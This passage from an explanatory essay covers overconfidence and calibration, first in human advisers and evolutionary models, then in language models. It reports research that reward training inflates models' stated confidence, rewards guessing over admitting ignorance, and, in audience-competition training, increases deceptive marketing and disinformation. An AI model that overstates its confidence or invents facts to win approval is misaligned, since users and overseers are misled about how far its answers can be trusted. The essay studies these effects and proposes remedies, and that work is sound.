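| 0.8 | 12.5% of claims |
| 0.4 | 25% of claims |
| 0.2 | 50% of claims |
| 0.1 | 100% of claims |

The same penalty deters unreliable people more than reliable ones, as in costly signalling. Suppose a confident claim gains the speaker 2, listeners check half of all claims, and a speaker caught being wrong loses 20. Someone who is wrong 40% of the time then loses 4 per claim on average, which is more than the gain, while someone who is wrong 10% of the time loses only 1. Confident claims would therefore come mainly from reliable people, even though many of them would be exaggerating.

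L includes only the extra loss from having sounded confident. Suppose listeners take 20 from a confident speaker who is wrong, but would have taken 15 from a cautious speaker for the same mistake. L is then 5, and even checking every claim would only cancel the gain. To measure the penalty for overconfidence, researchers therefore have to compare confident and cautious speakers who are equally wrong.

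Penalties also affect bluffers and self-deceivers differently. When listeners check half of all claims, a bluffer who knows that she is wrong 40% of the time will stop exaggerating. A self-deceived speaker with the same record may think she is wrong only 10% of the time. She expects to gain 1, so the threat of a penalty does not deter her. She actually loses 2, and repeated losses might eventually correct her opinion of herself or drive her out of business.

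### Evidence that listeners punish confident mistakes

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don’t)*, asked participants to choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident. Credibility depended on calibration, or whether a witness was confident when right and unsure when wrong, rather than on confidence or accuracy alone. The researchers think that people assume confidence is a good guide to accuracy until they learn otherwise about a particular speaker. In an earlier experiment by the same group, an error badly damaged a confident witness's credibility but did much less harm to a cautious witness's.

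Job applicants can suffer in the same way. In an experiment reported in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019), participants at first preferred overconfident applicants to modest ones. They passed over the overconfident applicants after learning that those applicants had exaggerated a crucial skill, even though the two groups of applicants were equally skilled.

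*Confidence as an expression of commitment* (Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, 2017) explains the penalties for overconfidence by treating confidence as a promise. A speaker who says "I'm certain" accepts that she will lose more if she is wrong, which gives listeners a reason to believe her. In the paper's experiments, participants received the same advice from a confident and an unconfident adviser and were more likely to follow the confident one. When the advice proved bad, they came to trust the unconfident adviser more.

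To test whether people lose trust in anyone whose advice they regret taking, whatever persuaded them to take it, Vullioud and colleagues also let participants choose between advisers who differed in competence. Participants followed the more competent adviser, and when his advice failed, they lost less trust in him than in a confident adviser whose advice had failed. This suggests that listeners hold speakers responsible for the confidence they express.

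An experiment by Sah and colleagues measured both what listeners think of overconfident advisers and how much they follow their advice. The 184 participants, mostly students, guessed the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. For each photograph, a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body named a ten-pound range, and participants could then revise their guess. Confident advisers claimed to be 95% sure on average, and cautious ones 30%. Participants learned the true weight for each of the first five photographs, on which their adviser was either always right or always wrong. At the end, they rated the adviser's credibility.

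| Adviser's record | Confident adviser's credibility | Cautious adviser's credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Right five times | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Wrong five times | 2.23 | 2.84 |

Confidence improved the reputation of accurate advisers and damaged that of inaccurate ones, but it had no clear effect on how closely people followed their advice. On the last five photographs, where participants received neither confidence levels nor feedback, they moved about 84% of the way towards the advice of advisers who had been right before and 54% towards that of advisers who had been wrong. Whether the advisers had earlier sounded confident made no detectable difference. An adviser who cared about influence but not reputation would have lost little by overclaiming, beyond what she lost by being wrong. The test was also easier for listeners than real life, where few advisers claim 95% confidence and are wrong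 every time.

### When nobody checks

In a second experiment, Sah and colleagues varied how easily 377 participants could learn whether their adviser was right. Some received this feedback free after each of five photographs, and some never received it. Others could buy it in advance for one lottery ticket, and could earn at most two tickets from each photograph. The table shows how far participants moved towards the advice.

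| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Cautious adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| For sale | 77% | 54% |
| None | 93% | 60% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance, but the other two are clearer. Confident advisers had more influence when feedback was missing or expensive, whether or not they were accurate.

Participants also checked confident advisers less often. They bought feedback on 32% of occasions when the adviser sounded unsure and 13% when the adviser sounded confident, and 65% of those with a confident adviser never bought any. In the earlier example, exaggerating brings a net loss when listeners check 32% of claims, but when they check 13%, it brings a gain of 2 against an expected loss of about 1. Sounding confident can therefore make a speaker less likely to be caught exaggerating.

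Not all of these participants were careless, since a check cost half of the most they could earn from a photograph and skipping it was often sensible. Reputation has a further problem outside the laboratory. A client who investigates an adviser bears the whole expense, but later clients share the benefit, so each client may check less than would be best for clients as a group.

### When exposure does no harm

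Even exposure does not always lead to a penalty. Anderson and his colleagues found that overconfident people gained status in groups, but mostly in situations where others were unlikely to discover their real ability. In the three studies in *When overconfidence is revealed to others* (Kennedy, Anderson and Moore, 2013), group members received clear, objective information about one another's performance. They still gave overconfident people at least as much status as those who judged themselves accurately. If L is zero in this way, exaggeration benefits people however often others check.

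Tenney and colleagues noticed that the witnesses who lost credibility had stated their confidence in words, whereas the people who kept their status had mostly shown it through posture and tone of voice. A confident manner is easier to deny because nobody can quote it or say exactly what it claimed. They tested this explanation by asking participants to choose a partner for a task of guessing emotions from photographs of faces. The pair's average score would determine the participant's chance of winning a prize.

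In the first experiment, some participants read statements from two men who had done a practice round. One was confident he had beaten the vast majority of people, and the other thought he had probably scored below average. Other participants watched videos in which the men only talked about their backgrounds. The confident man spread his arms over the chairs beside him and spoke boldly, while the cautious man hunched forward, looked down and spoke softly. Participants chose a partner, learned that both men had scored below average, and chose again. The table gives the results of this experiment and three variations.

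| Candidates | How they showed confidence | Chose the confident candidate at first | Chose him or her after seeing the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men (444 participants) | Words | 68% | 40% |
| | Manner | 69% | 67% |
| Women (311 participants) | Words | 69% | 38% |
| | Manner | 71% | 66% |
| Men, with live meetings for manner (256 participants) | Words | 60% | 37% |
| | Manner | 66% | 65% |
| Men on identical videos (536 participants) | Manner during the practice round | 83% | 47% |
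| | Manner during another task | 77% | 63% |

In the last experiment, everyone watched the same videos of men tapping at a tablet, either nodding fluently or hesitating. Half the participants believed the men were doing the practice round, and half believed they were rating products. A confident manner lost most of its advantage when it was clearly about the task the man had done badly. The appeal of a bold manner therefore does not fully explain why people forgive misplaced confidence. In another experiment, two men denied ever having been confident. Participants found the denial much more believable from the man who had only acted confidently (3.6 on a six-point scale) than from the one who had said he was confident (2.3).

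The confident candidates were still penalised. In the first experiment, participants rated each man's desirability as a partner from 1 to 6. After they saw the scores, the confident man's rating fell by 1.6 points if he had boasted in words and by 1.3 if he had shown confidence only in his manner. The cautious man's rating did not fall if he had warned them in words, but it fell by 0.6 if he had only seemed timid. The gap between the two men's falls was therefore larger when they used words, and about two thirds of the increase came from the credit that participants gave to explicit modesty. The women's ratings followed the same pattern. In the experiment with live meetings, however, more than half of the increase came from the confident man's larger fall when he boasted in words.

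Viewers evidently read a bold manner as a claim about the matter at hand, though a vague one. Tenney and colleagues tested this with videos of two business advisers announcing decisions. Even participants who watched without sound thought the bolder adviser was surer of those particular decisions, rating his confidence in them at 4.9 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3.3 for the other. This addresses the objection that a man who relaxes while talking about his home town has claimed nothing about his skill at guessing emotions, and so has not been overconfident.

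Competition among advisers can make penalties less effective by increasing the gain from exaggeration. Suppose two advisers want the same client, and this raises the gain from sounding surer from 2 to 4. If a claim has a 0.4 chance of being wrong and an adviser loses 20 when a check finds an error, an adviser gains on average by exaggerating unless the client checks at least half of all claims. An honest adviser may then lose clients before her better record becomes known. Tenney and colleagues cite Radzevick and Moore's 2011 study of competing advisers as one of the studies in which people treated overconfident individuals as though they were competent.

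### Listeners who distrust certainty

Some listeners penalise high confidence before they know whether the speaker is right. Palmeira and Heath used a test whose questions have tempting but wrong answers to measure how reflective people were. Less reflective people took a forecaster's high confidence as a sign of expertise, while more reflective people tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and preferred moderately confident advisers. The pattern appeared in judgements about financial advice, product performance and sports results.

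Reflective listeners can penalise a bold claim without checking it, so the penalty can restrain speakers whose claims nobody will ever verify. If a bold claim gains the speaker 2 points with each unreflective listener and loses 3 with each reflective one, the speaker benefits overall only when fewer than 40% of the audience are reflective. But these listeners react to a tone of voice or a stated number, so the penalty also hurts an expert who has good reason to be sure.

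Palmeira and Heath also found that forecasters seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. A forecaster could even seem more expert after lowering her average confidence, provided that she also varied it more. Variation is a sensible clue to expertise, because someone who is 55% sure of one match and 90% sure of another appears to know something about each, while someone who is 90% sure of every match may say so out of habit. But a forecaster who knows nothing could easily fake this by varying her numbers at random, and people would need a record of her results to see that her 90% forecasts came true no more often than her 55% ones.

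### Bluffing and overconfidence under sanctions

These experiments last an hour or less, so they cannot show how penalties affect a population over many generations of learning or selection. Li and colleagues address this with a resource competition model that extends the Johnson-Fowler contest by separating what a player believes about his strength from what he displays to others.

Each player has a fixed real strength between 0 and 1. His believed strength is his real strength plus his overconfidence, and his displayed strength is his real strength plus his bluff. He claims a resource if his believed strength exceeds his rival's displayed strength, after subtracting a discount that is the same for everyone. The contest then proceeds as in the Johnson-Fowler model.

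Suppose Max has a real strength of 0.4, overconfidence of 0.5 and a bluff of 0.6. His rival Tom has a real strength of 0.6, overconfidence of 0.2 and a bluff of 0.1.

| | Real strength | Believed strength | Displayed strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Tom | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

If nobody discounts displays, Max compares his 0.9 with Tom's 0.7 and claims. Tom compares his 0.8 with Max's 1.0 and withdraws, so the weaker player gets the resource without a fight. Max needed both biases, because without overconfidence he would have withdrawn too, and if he hadn't bluffed, Tom would have fought him and won. If everyone discounts displays by 0.3, Tom sees Max as a 0.7 and claims. They fight, Max loses, and everyone can see that he was weaker than he looked.

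Li and colleagues add a sanction for players whom a fight exposes in this way. The sanction applies with a fixed probability and reduces the loser's overconfidence and bluff to the lowest levels currently in the population. Players who escape it may copy a neighbour's biases, and are more likely to do so if the neighbour earned more. They can copy either bias without the other.

In the simulation without sanctions, players who bluffed little disappeared first. Overconfident players then did best among the remaining bluffers, and the population ended with high levels of both bluffing and overconfidence. With sanctions, the population never settled on one combination of the two. Some players had recently been made modest by the sanction, while others bluffed a lot and were moderately overconfident.

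Bluffing always settled at a higher level than overconfidence. A bluff helps immediately by making rivals withdraw, whereas overconfidence only leads a player to claim more often, which can end in a lost fight. Sanctions also had less effect on bluffing. When players could overrate themselves by more than the whole range of real strength, punishing just 30% of exposed losers greatly reduced this excessive overconfidence but hardly changed bluffing. Under the harshest conditions, with every exposed loser punished and the largest discount, overconfidence almost vanished, but bluffing fell to a minimum only where each player had four neighbours and the resource was valuable relative to the loss from fighting. It remained more common where players had eight or sixteen neighbours.

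The discount reduced both biases more than the probability of punishment did. Raising that probability lowered them only slightly, because players can be punished only after a fight, and a successful bluff prevents the fight that would expose it. The confident advisers in the experiment by Sah and colleagues similarly avoided exposure when their tone discouraged people from buying feedback. A larger discount leads players to challenge more displays, so more bluffers have to prove their strength. When the discount was negative, meaning that players took displays at more than face value, both biases rose to their maximum.

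In the model of Li and colleagues, stronger players evolved more overconfidence and larger bluffs than weaker ones, because strong players win most of the fights that would otherwise expose them. Dawson and de Meza's signalling theory predicts a similar link, but for a more complicated reason. A finding that abler people are more overconfident would therefore fit either theory.

The model leaves out several things that matter for human honesty. Individuals in it lose nothing by punishing others. Punishment corrects a loser's opinion of himself as easily as it stops him boasting, but self-deceived people often explain their defeats away. Belief and display also evolve separately in the model, so sincere overconfidence never makes a display more convincing, whereas Trivers thought it did.

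### Where do honesty norms come from?

If checks are rare and people can evade them, fear of exposure is probably not the only thing that keeps speakers honest. In 2010 the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and his colleagues argued that communication stays reliable mainly because of listeners. Liars could easily exploit listeners who believed everything, so the researchers concluded that humans must have evolved "epistemic vigilance", a set of mental abilities for judging whom and what to believe.

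Michaelian (2013), in *The evolution of testimony*, replies that listeners may watch for lies without being good at catching them. Research on lie detection has found only a few weak signs of deception. People can detect lies reliably when they stop to think about what they have heard, but they seldom do because it takes effort. Michaelian concludes that communication is reliable mainly because most speakers are honest most of the time.

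Michaelian's argument concerns lies, so it bears on bluffing more than on self-deception. A sincere but overconfident speaker would pass a perfect lie detector, so listeners need to judge her competence to guard against her. Michaelian suggests but does not fully argue that this kind of vigilance also contributes little, because people are usually right about what they say.

If speakers are mostly honest even when listeners rarely check their claims, something else must restrain them. Some philosophers look to the norms of assertion. Mitchell Green treats assertion as a commitment. Someone who asserts that a bridge is safe becomes answerable for it, so others may ask for her reasons, and her credibility suffers if the bridge is unsafe. Saying "I'd guess it's safe" commits her to less. On this view, a speaker who reports her confidence tells listeners how much blame she will accept. Peter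 Graham argues that social norms help keep assertions truthful, partly because people absorb the norms and follow them for their own sake.

An absorbed norm can greatly reduce how much checking a community needs. Suppose a speaker feels uncomfortable when she exaggerates, even if no one finds out, and this discomfort offsets 1.5 of her gain of 2 in the original example. Her gain falls to 0.5, while the expected penalty is still 8q. She now benefits from exaggerating only if listeners check fewer than one claim in sixteen, down from one in four. The discomfort does not restrain a self-deceived speaker, because she does not know that she is exaggerating.

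A norm that reports should match beliefs also requires people to know how sure they are and to agree on what their words mean. Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020), in *Knowing Ourselves Together*, propose that people learn these skills from others in their culture. They divide the learning into three parts:

- **Discrimination** is telling a feeling of uncertainty apart from other feelings, such as fear. A coach who tells a nervous athlete that she is "keyed up" teaches her not to mistake excitement for being unprepared.
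- **Interpretation** is working out what a feeling of confidence indicates. Teachers warn children that if a question in a difficult test seems easy, they may have fallen for a trap.
- **Broadcasting** is expressing confidence in a way that others understand. Speakers need to agree that "certain" is stronger than "sure", and also whether "sure" means 85% or 75%.

There is good evidence that people can learn such things. When experimenters made false statements easy to read and true ones hard to read, participants began to treat ease of reading as a sign of falsehood. People given feedback on their confidence in a visual task became better calibrated in that task and in a memory task. Groups making joint decisions soon develop a shared way of expressing confidence, and those that coordinate better on it are more accurate. People within a culture generally agree on which expressions of confidence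 are stronger, but disagree about the exact probabilities they convey.

Cultures also differ in how much confidence people express. Students from the United States, Australia and New Zealand express more confidence in their decisions than students from Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Heyes and colleagues cite brain imaging as a sign that the difference reflects more than rules of politeness. But they warn that researchers too easily treat differences in reported confidence as differences in private confidence. Women may report less confidence than men, and finance professionals more than other people, partly because they have learned different conventions for expressing it.

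Heyes and colleagues also make the stronger claim that cultural selection has improved these skills over generations. Groups whose members report confidence accurately make better joint decisions, so people have reason to teach the skill to those they work with. More skilled people may also be better teachers. Useful habits could then spread without anyone understanding why they work.

But cultural selection could also favour exaggeration. Heyes and colleagues mention that drama schools, and debating societies at fee-paying schools, teach people to act confidently. A pupil who learns to sound sure may do well while the people who believe her lose out, and others may copy her. Whether honest or exaggerated reporting spreads should depend on the same gains, checks and penalties as before. The proposal does not cover these, so it explains how people could learn to report their confidence accurately,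 but not why they would do so when exaggeration benefits them.

Researchers had barely begun to investigate cultural selection when Heyes and colleagues wrote. Heyes and colleagues knew of no studies comparing cultures on how well people's confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones, rather than on overall confidence. Twin studies had found a genetic contribution to overall confidence but had not examined how well people's confidence makes this distinction. No one had tested a central prediction of the theory, that people who are good at judging their own accuracy pass the skill on to those who work with them.

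## Does reward training make an AI system's confidence reports less accurate?

Companies shape language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by rewarding some answers more than others. If they reward confident answers more than doubtful ones, a model could learn to exaggerate its confidence without anyone intending it, much as pupils at a debating society learn to sound sure because audiences reward it.

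Developers train such a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next word in a huge collection of text, and a program adjusts it to give more probability to the word that actually comes next. Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good sample answers. Reward training, or reinforcement learning, follows. The model produces many answers, each answer gets a score, and the program makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores can come from people, from a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer, or from an automatic comparison with a known solution.

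### Measuring a model's confidence

Researchers use four main measures.

| Measure | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer probability | The model gives option A a 60% probability of being its next word |
| Stated percentage | "I am 90% sure it is A" |
| Wording | "It is definitely A", or "It may be A" |
| Declining to answer | "I don't know" |

The first measure comes from inside the model, and users rarely see it. The other three are confidence reports. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions of some kind correctly. If it assigns its answers a 60% probability but reports 90% confidence to users, only the report is exaggerated, as in a bluff. If the answer probability is also 90%, the internal estimate is inflated too, which is closer to self-deception. Neither comparison requires the model to have beliefs or intentions.

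Pretraining tends to make answer probabilities accurate. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next word. If A follows 60% of the time and B 40%, a model that gives A a probability of 80% has an average penalty of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for a model that gives it 60%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) generalize this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They reason that if a model's high probabilities were too high as a group, scaling them all down would reduce the penalty, and that training tends to find such simple improvements.

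Rewards for correct answers have a different effect. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and A is again right 60% of the time and B the other 40%. The model would be right 60% of the time if it always answered A, but only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time if it answered A in 60% of cases and B in the rest. Reward training therefore pushes the probability of answering A towards 100%, although A is right no more often than before. A very high answer probability may then show only which answer is the model's best guess, while information about how likely that guess is to be right may survive elsewhere in the model.

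### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Many tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average, so guessing beats declining to answer whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues compare a model that declines to answer when it doesn't know with one that always guesses. If each knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions, and a guess at any of the others has a 20% chance of being right, the first model scores 60 and makes no false statements. The second scores 68 on average, but makes 32 false statements.

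A penalty for errors can reverse this ranking. If a wrong answer loses k points, answering earns p − (1 − p)k on average. By the earlier rule for risky attempts, it is worthwhile only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the penalty should be

k = t/(1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but under their formula a penalty of 2 corresponds to t = 2/3. The table compares the two ways of grading.

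| Chance that the answer is right | Average score with no penalty | Average score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

In the example with 100 questions, the model that declines still scores 60 under this penalty, while the guesser's score falls to 68 − 96 = −28.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth used a language model to grade answers on a scale, and they suspect it could still score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains falsehoods. They propose adding penalties for wrong answers to the established tests and stating the confidence threshold for answering in the instructions, because a few specialised tests of honesty would have little influence compared with the rest.

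Their argument concerns incentives, and they did not train a model to test it. It is also a better explanation of why models guess than of why they state inflated percentages. A right-or-wrong grader that looks only at the answer gives "A, but I'm only 20% sure" the same score as "definitely A", so the reward gives no incentive to keep stated confidence accurate.

One of their examples does suggest a gap between a model's estimate and its report. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The variation suggests that the model assigned no single date a high probability, yet it stated a definite date each time.

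Calibration would not remove all such errors. A model that has never seen a person's birthday could correctly give every date the same tiny probability and still almost always be wrong if it had to name one. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a calibrated pretrained model should get roughly 20% or more of birthdays wrong. Saying "I don't know" avoids these errors, but right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for it.

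### Calibration before and after post-training

The first well-known evidence came from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. A figure in the report, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, shows that the pretrained model's answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy. After reinforcement learning, they matched it much less closely.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) makes the same comparison for six models whose pretrained and post-trained versions are both public. The models answered four-option questions from 57 subjects. The researchers measured calibration error by sorting the models' confidence levels into ten bands, finding the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each band, and averaging the gaps, with more weight given to bands with more answers. For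 comparison, the overconfident speaker in the opening example of calibration has an error of 13 points.

Post-training and the chat format in which people normally use these models together raised average accuracy from 68% to 73%. The next table shows the average calibration error across the six models, in percentage points.

| How confidence was measured | Pretrained version | Post-trained version in chat format |
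|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 6 | 22 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if an answer is correct | 10 | 29 |
| Stated percentage | 39 | 61 |
| Choice of words from "very low" to "very high" | 34 | 50 |

On the first measure, post-training itself added 13.1 points of error, and the chat format added another 2.7. The increase varied widely between models. Error rose from 6 points to 11 in the larger Llama model and from 6 to 42 in the smaller Gemma model.

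After post-training, calibration worsened on every measure, for the answer probabilities as well as the confidence reports. The reports were far less accurate than the answer probabilities even before post-training. For the last three measures, the researchers asked about each of the four options in turn, only one of which was correct. The post-trained models' stated percentages were about as badly calibrated as those of a model that claimed to be 86% sure of every option, which would have an error of 61 points.

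The same experiments show that a model, unlike a bluffer, may not have a single internal estimate that its reports depart from. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented identical answers either as the model's own or as the user's. Models expressed more confidence in answers presented as their own. The average gap was 16 points when confidence was measured by the probability the model assigned to "true", 18 when it was stated as a percentage and 27 when it was expressed in words.

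The post-trained versions had undergone both supervised fine-tuning and reward training, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which one model, Qwen3-8B, was rewarded only for correct solutions to mathematical problems. During training, its average confidence rose from about 88% to above 98% and varied less between answers. Its reasoning became more accurate, but a measure of its calibration error on problems from a mathematics competition rose from 0.312 to 0.362. One would expect this if the reward pushed the model to settle on its best guess, but the result comes from a single model and a small set of problems.

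Reward training does not destroy all the information in a model's confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) examined models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and found that in reward-trained models, confidence becomes informative only after the model has settled on one approach to the problem. When the researchers collected several answers to each problem and weighted them by the confidence from informative parts of the reasoning, accuracy was 6.1 percentage points higher than with a simple majority vote. Inflated confidence can still be useful to someone who knows how to interpret it, as with the truck drivers who overrated their rank.

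A simple explanation for the general pattern is that developers reward what they measure. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that standard training will keep damaging calibration as long as developers judge models mainly by accuracy. On this account, the damage occurs because the score leaves out confidence, even if no one prefers overconfident models.

### Judges who prefer confident answers

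The score sometimes favours overconfidence. Many requests, such as those for advice about a lawsuit, have no answer key, so developers rely on the approval of people or of a reward model, a second model trained to predict people's preferences. A person or reward model that misses an error cannot penalise the confidence with which it was stated. As with human speakers, exaggeration is advantageous when checks are rare enough.

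Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models prefer answers that state high confidence. They took two copies of the same answer and added a random confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 for one and from 0 to 3 for the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when people had rejected the answer as the worse of two. The models were also much less able to pick the better of two different answers when it had a low score and the worse one had a high score.

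The same researchers compared models from just before and just after reward training, which excludes the effect of supervised fine-tuning. They asked the models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The ratings were spread across the scale before reward training and were mostly near the top afterwards. In further experiments with two models and six sets of questions, ordinary reward training generally improved accuracy but made calibration worse.

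To test whether the preference for high scores affected training, Leng and colleagues adjusted the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. Models trained with the adjusted version were better calibrated than models trained on the same prompts with the original. On a set of school mathematics problems, one model's calibration error was 6.4 points lower than after ordinary reward training, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher. This is good evidence that the bias in the reward model caused part of the overconfidence. The source of the bias is less clear. Leng and colleagues note that the data used to train reward models rarely include explicit confidence scores, so the preference for high scores need not mean that human judges had rewarded boasting.

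Human readers do seem easy to impress. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answers were right. The participants saw each question and the model's explanation of its answer, but not the probability the model assigned to that answer. Most could not have judged the harder questions themselves. The models, now several generations old, correctly answered 50% to 63% of the questions chosen for the study.

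Participants overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. The researchers then had the models open their explanations with doubtful, moderate or confident wording to match the answer probability. With these explanations, participants estimated the models' accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

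In this experiment, the models' internal probabilities contained useful information that their ordinary explanations did not convey. What the models reported therefore differed from what they estimated, though a long explanation expresses confidence more vaguely than a stated percentage does. Steyvers and colleagues did not train models on the participants' judgements. If developers did so, a model could raise its score by writing longer explanations, much as a job candidate can benefit from a confident manner without making any specific claim.

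### Models that compete for an audience

Speakers compete for approval when an audience chooses between them, as with the two advisers who wanted the same client. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied a similar pressure on language models. They trained models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that won more approval from simulated audiences, and measured how the content changed.

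| Setting | Gain with the audience | Change in content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The changes occurred even when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. The percentages are relative increases, so their importance depends on how common the behaviour was at first. If 2 posts in 100 had contained disinformation, a 188.6% increase would raise that to about 6.

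El and Zou measured false and misleading content, not calibration. A seller who invents a product feature misrepresents a fact, whatever confidence he expresses. Their result is still relevant, because a model that gains by inventing facts would probably also gain by understating its uncertainty about them. Real customers may be harder to please than simulated ones, particularly if they can return the product and leave a bad review.

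### How often do leading models guess?

The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures overclaiming with 3,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate shows how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer, so it can be much higher than the share of all questions the model gets wrong. If a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%, although it got only 10% of all questions wrong.

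The table combines figures from two Artificial Analysis publications, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Effort is a setting for how much computing a model does before it answers.

| Model | Company | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 11% |
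| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Maximum | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 59% |

Overclaiming thus varies greatly among leading models, and reward training does not force all of them to the same level. The rate of overclaiming can also change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. The rate then rose again in GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's rate also rose, from 4% in Argon to 11% in Carbon, while accuracy increased by 10 points.

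The choice of grading can decide which of two of these models looks better. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, and its rate of 11% means that it got about 5% of them wrong. Claude Opus 5.5's published scores imply that it answered about 65% correctly and 17% wrongly. Claude scores higher if only correct answers count. But Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, and Gemini leads on that by 54 to 48. Of the answers each model gave, about one in 14 of Gemini's was wrong, compared with about one in five of Claude's.

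A low rate does not require great knowledge, since the small model LFM3-1.7B has a rate of only 8%. A model with a high rate can also have a good net score. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, because it answers 79% of the questions correctly, although these figures imply that it gives wrong answers to more than half of the rest.

These comparisons do not show what caused the differences, because the figures come without details of how each company rewarded its models. The rate also does not measure how sure an answer sounds, so a model that guesses but warns the user gets the same rate as one that guesses confidently.

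### How far does the evolutionary comparison hold?

Like natural selection, reward training favours whatever has succeeded, whether or not it is accurate. Right-or-wrong grading is like a Johnson-Fowler contest in which fighting does the contestants no harm, because a wrong answer loses no points. The best policy is therefore to answer every time. Rewarding answers that judges approve of is closer to the models of persuasion, in which exaggeration succeeds when listeners can't see the error.

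The comparison is also weaker because animals and people suffer from their own mistakes, which limits how overconfident they can become. Ana the builder, for example, would suffer if she had to pay the fine for lateness. But a false answer lowers a model's score only if the scoring includes a penalty, and the user suffers any harm the answer causes.

The people who design the score can add that penalty, whereas nobody chose the payoffs in ancestral contests. For example, the overall index in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on the factual questions a weight of 10% and avoiding wrong guesses a weight of 5%. If a model answers 60 of 100 such questions correctly and declines the other 40, guessing right on one of the 40 would raise its index by 0.1 points. Guessing wrong would raise its hallucination rate from 0 to 2.5%, which would lower the index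 by 0.125 points. The guess is worthwhile only if its chance of being right is above 56%, whereas any guess would be worthwhile if the index counted accuracy alone. Designers can also reward the stated confidence itself. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a 2025 method by Damani and colleagues that does this.

Rewards can also be independent of how other models perform. A model that earns a point for each correct answer cannot gain when a rival backs down, as overconfident individuals can in contests. Relative success does matter when companies compete for the top place in published rankings, or when users choose the chatbot that sounds most capable. A company that trained its model to admit ignorance could then lose customers to one that did not, even if both companies would prefer all models to be candid.

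Finally, developers can check a model's answers far more easily than a client can investigate an adviser. When the correct answer is already known, a program can score every claim, and the model cannot discourage checks by sounding sure. A model that learns to admit doubt on such questions may or may not do the same when it advises on a lawsuit, where developers still depend on evaluators who can miss its mistakes.

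## Which rewards make calibrated reports the best policy for an AI system?

A penalty for wrong answers can teach a model when to say "I don't know", but not which percentage to report. A right answer earns the same reward whether the model was 76% or 99% sure. Designers can reward accurate percentages with a proper scoring rule, under which reporting the true probability earns the best expected score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports that meteorologists developed these rules in the 1950s to encourage honest forecasts and to compare forecasters.

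### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The best-known scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared gap between the reported probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and lower scores are better. A report of 90% scores 0.01 when the answer is right and 0.81 when it is wrong.

Suppose an answer has a true chance p of being right and the model reports q. Its expected loss is

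p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

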